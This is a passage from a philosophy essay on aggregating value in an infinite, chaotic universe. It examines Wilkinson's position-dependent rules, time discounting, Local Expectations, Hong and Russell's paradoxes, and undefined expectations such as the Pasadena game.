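It may weaken it more than that. In another example from *Infinite aggregation*, a family will celebrate Christmas at the same house every year forever, unless one generation moves. The celebrations would be just as good at the new house, so moving seems to make the world neither better nor worse. But if we start from a point nearer to the old house, the growing ball reaches each Christmas there slightly before it would reach the same Christmas at the new one, so the total for staying is ahead by 1 for a short interval each time.

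Wilkinson says that these intervals shrink fast enough to have a finite total length, which would make the outcomes equally good. This appears to be a mistake. On the paper's measure of distance, the interval for a Christmas *t* years away is roughly proportional to 1/*t*, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The area therefore favours whichever address is nearer the starting point. Because the result depends on the starting point, the rule leaves the outcomes incomparable, even if the family moves by only a millimetre.

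Relativity adds another problem, because the time between two events depends on how the observer is moving. Observers in relative motion could add up the same values in different orders and disagree about which outcome is better. In *Aggregation in an Infinite, Relativistic Universe*, Wilkinson calls this absurd and modifies the theory so that the ranking is the same for everyone. In *Infinite aggregation*, Wilkinson mentions a relativistic version that keeps the ranking the same by using a different measure of distance, which need not increase when events are further apart in space or time.

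### What position-dependence costs

One surprising implication, Wilkinson says, is that we should care more about benefiting people in every second future year than in every third. Infinitely many people benefit either way, and their lives could be exactly alike. But the first policy benefits people in three of every six years, and the second in only two.

That seems like the right answer, but the same reasoning can conflict with the interests of everyone involved. *Infinite aggregation* describes an infinite line of dancers and two possible dances. Each person gets the same value, either 1 or 0, from both dances, but stands in a different place in each. The values along the line are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on in the first dance, and 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on in the second. A view that satisfies Pareto for positions ranks the first dance higher, although nobody is better off in it.

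The example is worse for Wilkinson's view if every dancer gets an extra 0.1 in the second dance. Each block of four positions then contains 1.4, compared with 2 in the first dance, so the view still ranks the first dance higher, even though every person is better off in the second. Askell objects to such views because ethics is concerned with people, not with how value is distributed over space and time. Wilkinson has some sympathy with this objection but considers widespread incomparability worse. That defence is much weaker if the area rule also leaves chaotic outcomes incomparable.

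Wilkinson also denies that the view is partial. Impartiality requires us to treat two groups of beneficiaries alike if they are equally large, but there is more than one way to measure the size of an infinite group. Mathematicians usually call two infinite sets equally large if their members can be paired off, which makes the even numbers as numerous as all the whole numbers. We can also measure how densely the members occur along a line, in which case a group with one person every second year is larger than a group with one person every third year.

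*A Puzzle about Sums* gives some independent support for letting position matter in infinite sums. Lee considers an infinite collection of iron balls and balloons, where the balloons count as negative weights. We can get any total we like by changing the order in which we add the weights, but Lee finds it hard to believe that the order of weighing could change what a collection weighs. Lee proposes taking the total to be the limit of the weight within an ever-larger region of space. The total then depends on where the items are, but not on the order of weighing.

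This makes position-dependence look less like a trick for rescuing utilitarianism. But weight is obviously connected to space, and it is less clear why the goodness of people's lives would be. Lee's method also requires the totals to approach a limit, which a random walk never does.

Michelle Hutchinson, who responded to Wilkinson's talk, found it "mind-boggling" that freeing many people from intestinal worms might not make the world better. Hutchinson saw this as a strong reason to accept position-dependence, but also found it very strange that the timing of value should matter. Egalitarianism is a possible precedent, since egalitarians may care whether value is spread out or concentrated. But Hutchinson thought it would be odd to accept egalitarianism only because the universe is infinite.

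Hutchinson then suggested our intuitions come entirely from life in this galaxy, so they may be a poor guide to infinite collections. The idea that position matters seemed more plausible to her if it applied only on that scale. She also thought time might matter more naturally than space, because we act at a particular moment and can affect only what comes later. She ended up unsure how implausible the view was.

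Wilkinson replied that the view gives the same rankings as ordinary consequentialism if the universe is finite. Even in an infinite universe, a benefit to someone here counts the same as an equal benefit to someone in ten years. Position leads to surprising results only when we compare infinite collections of positions. This is a good reply to the worry that the view favours some people over others, but it is less reassuring about how often the surprising results will arise, since nearly every act in a chaotic universe with an infinite future affects infinitely many positions.

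Time discounting, which is common in economics, gives value less weight the later it occurs, usually by a fixed percentage each year. At 1% a year, one person today counts for as much as about 21,000 people a thousand years from now. Wilkinson calls such unequal weights "morally kind of awful". They violate Finite Anonymity, since moving a benefit from a later generation to an earlier one counts as an improvement.

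But discounting does solve the problem of chaos. With one random step of +1 or −1 each year and a discount rate of 1%, the later differences add up to a finite total with a typical size of about 7. Saving the five then has roughly a 71% chance of turning out better, and the expected difference is still 4. Tarsney and Wilkinson point out that discounting also greatly weakens the case for longtermism, the view that we should prioritize improving the far future. A lower rate would treat future people more equally, but it would also give chaotic effects more weight. At 0.1% a year, the chance that saving the five turns out better is only about 57%, and it approaches 50% as the rate approaches zero.

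## Can acts be ranked even if their outcomes are incomparable?

To find an act's expected value, we normally add up the value within each possible outcome and then average the totals. In an infinite and chaotic world, those totals don't exist. But we could compare acts without them if we first average the value at each location across the possible outcomes, and then add up the differences between the acts.

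The philosopher Frank Arntzenius proposed a rule of this kind, and Bostrom describes one that uses infinitely large numbers and has much the same effect. Wilkinson calls the shared idea Local Expectations and also counts Meacham as a supporter, although Meacham's *Too Much of a Good Thing* presents its own rule as a rival to Arntzenius's.

### Averaging before adding

In this example, the locations are positions in space and time, and an unpredictable coin toss determines which of two futures follows each act. The later numbers in the table measure value relative to an average future, and the patterns continue forever.

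| Act and coin toss | At the tracks | Later positions |
|---|---|---|
| Save five, heads | 5 | 1, −1, 1, −1, … |
| Save five, tails | 5 | −1, 1, −1, 1, … |
| Save one, heads | 1 | −1, 1, −1, 1, … |
| Save one, tails | 1 | 1, −1, 1, −1, … |

At every later position, both acts have an average value of zero. Saving the five is therefore ahead by 4 + 0 + 0 + … = 4, whatever order we add the terms in. Real chaos involves far more possible futures, but the calculation is the same as long as we can't foresee which act will be better for any later position.

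Adding within each outcome first gives no answer. If the coin lands heads, saving the five is ahead by 4 at the tracks and then by 2, −2, 2, −2 and so on. The total depends on the order in which we add these differences, and the same is true for tails, so there is nothing to average. (Counting in order of time would rank these regular patterns, but not the random walk they stand in for.)

### Ignoring what nobody can predict

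Tarsney and Wilkinson defend a more cautious principle, Sum of Value-Probability Differences. It compares prospects, which are probability distributions over the outcomes an act might have. Let *P*(*l*, *v*) be the probability that location *l* has value *v* under one prospect, and *Q*(*l*, *v*) the probability under another. The first prospect is better if

Σ *v* × [*P*(*l*, *v*) − *Q*(*l*, *v*)] > 0,

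where we add over every location and every level of value. The prospects are equally good if the sum is zero. As with Sum of Differences, missing locations count as 0, and the sum may be infinite but can't depend on the order of adding. This makes the principle weaker than Local Expectations, which lets us finish each location before we move on to the next.

In the coin-toss example, each later position has an equal chance of 1 and −1 whichever act we choose, so all the later terms are zero. The terms at the tracks are 5 × (1 − 0) and 1 × (0 − 1), which add up to 4.

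For the same reason, Tarsney and Wilkinson think we can usually ignore what happens after heat death. Even if our acts determine which Boltzmann brains appear then, we have no evidence that any particular brain is more likely after one act than after another, so these brains add only zeros to the comparison.

This is a good answer to the worry that chaos leaves us with no reason to save anyone. Wilkinson raised that worry in the 2019 talk and co-wrote this reply to it four years later. But the reply shows only that the prospect of saving the five is better, not that saving them makes the world better, because the two outcomes are still incomparable.

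The reply also depends on what the locations are. If they are people, saving the five gives their possible descendants a chance of existing, and saving the one does the same for that person's. If both family lines might continue forever, the terms in favour of each act could add up to infinity, and the principle wouldn't rank the acts. If the locations are positions, the problem disappears because it doesn't matter who lives there. But adding up value by position can rank one outcome above another in which everyone is better off, as with Wilkinson's dancers. Boltzmann brains have no ancestors, so for them the reply may work whether locations are people or positions.

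### When every possible outcome is worse

Wilkinson objects that Local Expectations can favour an act that is certain to make things worse. In an example called Egregious Energy, we decide whether to use a new energy source. It brings great benefits until its fuel runs out, and the longer it takes to get working, the longer the benefits last. It also causes pollution that fades over an infinite future but never disappears. The same people will live at the same positions whatever we decide.

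The table shows how much each person gains or loses if we use the energy source.

| Outcome | Probability | Person 1 | Persons 2–3 | Persons 4–7 | Persons 8–15 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | … |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | … |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1/8 | … |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | … |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Average | | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 | … |

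Once the fuel has run out, infinitely many groups each lose 1 in total, so every outcome has a finite gain and an infinite loss. Yet every person gains on average. Person 4, for instance, has a 1/8 chance of gaining 2 and a 3/4 chance of losing 1/4, for an average gain of 1/16. The average gains add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so Local Expectations implies that we should use the energy source.

Wilkinson finds it undeniable that a prospect is worse if all its outcomes are worse. A defender of Local Expectations could reply that the energy source improves every person's prospects. But Wilkinson also argues that Local Expectations must be sensitive to something other than how good the outcomes are. In the first outcome, the gains and losses of the first seven people cancel out, so replacing all seven values with 0 leaves the outcome exactly as good. If we do the same in the other outcomes,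 nobody gains on average any more, and Local Expectations gives the opposite verdict.

The example needs infinitely many possible outcomes, since a weighted average of finitely many negative totals is always negative. Meacham's paper assumes finitely many, so it doesn't cover the example.

Wilkinson's alternative is called expectations of differences. We choose one outcome as a baseline, add up how far each outcome differs from it, and average these sums for each act. If the baseline is the world without the energy source, that world scores 0 and every outcome of using the source scores minus infinity, so we should not use the source.

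A stronger version can compare some outcomes that differ by infinite amounts. Suppose we can either give people values of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on for certain, or take a gamble with an even chance of 3 for everyone or 0 for everyone. Compared with the certain option, we gain 2, 3, 2, 3 and so on if we win the gamble, and lose only 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on if we don't. The possible gain is more than twice as good as the loss is bad, so the gamble is better.

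Neither version can handle chaos, because the simpler one requires a sum for each outcome and the stronger one requires a ranking of the outcomes from worst to best. (Tarsney and Wilkinson's claim that every existing proposal for ranking prospects implies their principle therefore seems too strong.) In a footnote, Wilkinson says that the stronger version, combined with an expansionist ranking of outcomes, gives verdicts in almost every realistic decision, and cites *Chaos, add infinitum* in support. But this requires a ranking that can handle chaotic outcomes, which the published area rule can't.

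### A wider conflict

Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, show that the conflict isn't limited to utilitarianism or to expected values. In one of their examples, infinitely many people belong to a Red Team or a Blue Team. Each team has cohorts of 2, 16, 512 and so on, with 2 to the power *n*² people in the *n*th. We flip a coin until it lands heads, and can choose between two games:

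- In One Team Wins, a separate toss picks a team. If the first heads comes on flip *n*, everyone in that team's *n*th cohort gets a cake.
- In Both Teams Can Win, everyone in the *n*th cohort of both teams gets a cake if the first heads comes on flip *n* + 1.

Each person has the same chance of a cake in both games, such as 1/8 for someone in the second cohort. But if the first heads comes on the third flip, One Team Wins gives out 512 cakes and Both Teams Can Win only 32. One Team Wins gives out more cakes however the coin lands, so it is certain to turn out better, even though it gives nobody a better chance of a cake.

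Hong and Russell prove that we can't accept all of the following principles:

- If a prospect is at least as good for everyone, it is at least as good overall.
- If one act is certain to turn out better than another, it is the better act.
- What some people lose can be outweighed by large enough gains to others.
- We can make up for the loss of a chance at one good with an equal or greater chance at some other good.

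The result covers many egalitarian and risk-averse theories. Hong and Russell think giving up the second principle amounts to changing the subject, but they consider every way of avoiding the result radical. If they are right about the second principle, Local Expectations is a poor general theory, even though it gives the right answer in the trolley case.

### Swapping the futures

We can reach that answer without Local Expectations. In the coin-toss table, we can swap heads and tails for saving the one without changing any of the probabilities. Both acts then lead to the same later values whichever way the coin lands, and saving the five is ahead by exactly 4. It is certain to turn out better, so it is the better act. If the merits of an act depend only on how probable its outcomes are, then saving the five was also the better act before the swap.

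The same argument works for real chaos if each complete future is as likely after one act as after the other. Egregious Energy is no objection to this argument, because the argument relies on the principle that an act certain to turn out better is better. The argument also assumes that two acts are equally good if they give the same probabilities to equally good outcomes. Wilkinson (2026) calls this assumption "intuitively very plausible" in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*.

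One could resist this by appealing to what Hong and Russell call Negative Dominance, the principle that one act isn't better than another if its outcome isn't better in any possible case. Before the swap, the outcomes were incomparable whether the coin landed heads or tails, so saving the five wouldn't count as the better act. But then the ranking of the acts would depend on which future goes with heads, even though the coin is fair. That is hard to believe, and harder still if Hájek is right that there is often no fact about what would have happened if we had acted otherwise. There would then be no correct way to match the futures of one act with those of the other, and we could compare only their probabilities.

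### Predictable effects on infinitely many people

All these arguments assume that the prospects for the far future are the same whichever act we choose. Tarsney and Wilkinson point out that some choices change those prospects. Reducing the risk of human extinction, for example, may also raise the chance that our descendants will create new universes or simulate infinitely many minds.

The principle ranks some of these cases easily. If we raise the chance of an infinite population from 50% to 51%, and all its members would have good lives, the sum is plus infinity. But if the values of the lives would be 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, the same change adds infinitely many terms of +0.01 and infinitely many of −0.01, so the principle gives no ranking.

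It also gives none if we make it one percentage point more likely that future people will have values of 2, 6, 2, 6 and so on instead of 3, 4, 3, 4 and so on. Local Expectations doesn't help, because half the people lose 0.01 on average and the other half gain 0.02. A position-dependent view could favour the change, since the gains are larger and equally common.

Tarsney and Wilkinson think that many everyday choices, such as what to eat for breakfast, may have no predictable effects of this kind. But they admit that the hard cases may be the ones longtermists care about. They say that if the best theories left most real choices incomparable, we would plausibly have good reason to reject the impartial, additive approach.

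The trolley case could be hard too. Bostrom doubts that our evidence about infinite possibilities ever balances exactly. It includes vague analogies, hunches and the opinions of various authorities, and it would be "almost miraculous" if these always cancelled out. The effect on population size, which troubles Greaves in the bednet case, may not balance either.

If a small imbalance fades quickly enough, for instance by halving in each period, the sum is still defined. But if an imbalance, however small, lasted forever and made some positions better in expectation and others worse, the sum would be undefined. I think this is the most serious weakness in the reply to Wilkinson's worry, because the reply works only if the effects of our acts are perfectly balanced or fade quickly enough.

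### Acting as if the world were finite

In her response to Wilkinson's talk, Hutchinson suggested a simpler solution. We don't know that the world is infinite. If an infinite world gives us no guidance, perhaps we should act as if it were finite, in which case we should save the five.

Bostrom had already proposed a rule like this. We first choose the acts that maximize the probability of an infinitely good world minus the probability of an infinitely bad one. If several acts tie, we choose the one with the highest expected value on the assumption that the world is finite. The argument for this tie-breaker is that the chosen act is better than the others if the world is finite and just as good if it is infinite. But according to Wilkinson's argument, the acts are not equally good if the world is infinite, because their outcomes are incomparable. Hutchinson therefore needs a stronger principle,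 on which an act is better if it is better in some possible case and not worse in any.

This stronger principle leads to a contradiction. Suppose that the world is equally likely to be finite or infinite, and that F and G are incomparable infinite futures.

| Act | If the world is finite | If the world is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| A | Two lives saved | F |
| B | One life saved | G |
| C | No lives saved | F, with a million more lives saved |

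Saving a million more lives doesn't make F comparable to G. So on Hutchinson's principle, A is better than B and B is better than C, which means A is better than C. But C is clearly better than A, since it gives up an even chance of saving two people for an even chance of saving a million.

We could limit the principle to choices in which all the available acts are incomparable if the world is infinite. But then whether A is better than B might depend on whether C is also available. Bostrom's own rule has a different problem, which he calls fanaticism. Its first step would justify a galactic-scale calamity to increase the probability of an infinitely good world by 0.00000000000001%.

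### When finite outcomes have no average

Even if we knew that the total value of the world was finite, its expected value might be undefined. The standard example is the Pasadena game, in which we flip a coin until it lands heads. If this happens on flip *n*, we win 2 to the power *n*, divided by *n*, if *n* is odd, and lose that amount if *n* is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …. The sum is about 0.69 in this order, but we can get any total by rearranging the terms.

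Wilkinson argues that the value of the future may have a similar problem. In one speculative model, civilisation spreads to clusters so far apart that the expansion of the universe cuts them off from one another. Each cluster may found new ones or die out, and the average year in a cluster is equally likely to be good or bad. If new clusters appear at the same rate as old ones die out, very large totals are probable enough that the average is infinity minus infinity, even though each possible total is finite.

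Uncertainty about the two rates can make the average undefined even if they don't balance exactly. For known rates, the average is finite if clusters die out faster than they multiply, and clusters might survive forever if they multiply faster. When clusters die out at rate *d* and multiply at a lower rate *b*, the expected number of cluster-years from one cluster is 1/(*d* − *b*), which grows without limit as the rates approach each other. So if we spread our probabilities evenly over rates near the balance, the average is still undefined.

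This problem requires neither chaos nor infinite outcomes, so we can't avoid it by acting as if the world were finite. But it is easier to fix, because each outcome has a definite total. Wilkinson's solution is to leave out equal shares of probability at the best and worst ends, average the rest, and take the limit as the omitted shares shrink to zero. If the future's possible totals are spread symmetrically around 0, the method gives the future a value of 0, and saving four extra lives raises this to 4. The method violates Independence, the standard axiom that mixing each of two options with the same third option should not change which is better. It also doesn't solve the problem chaos creates for expected values in an infinite world, where the outcomes have no totals to put in order.
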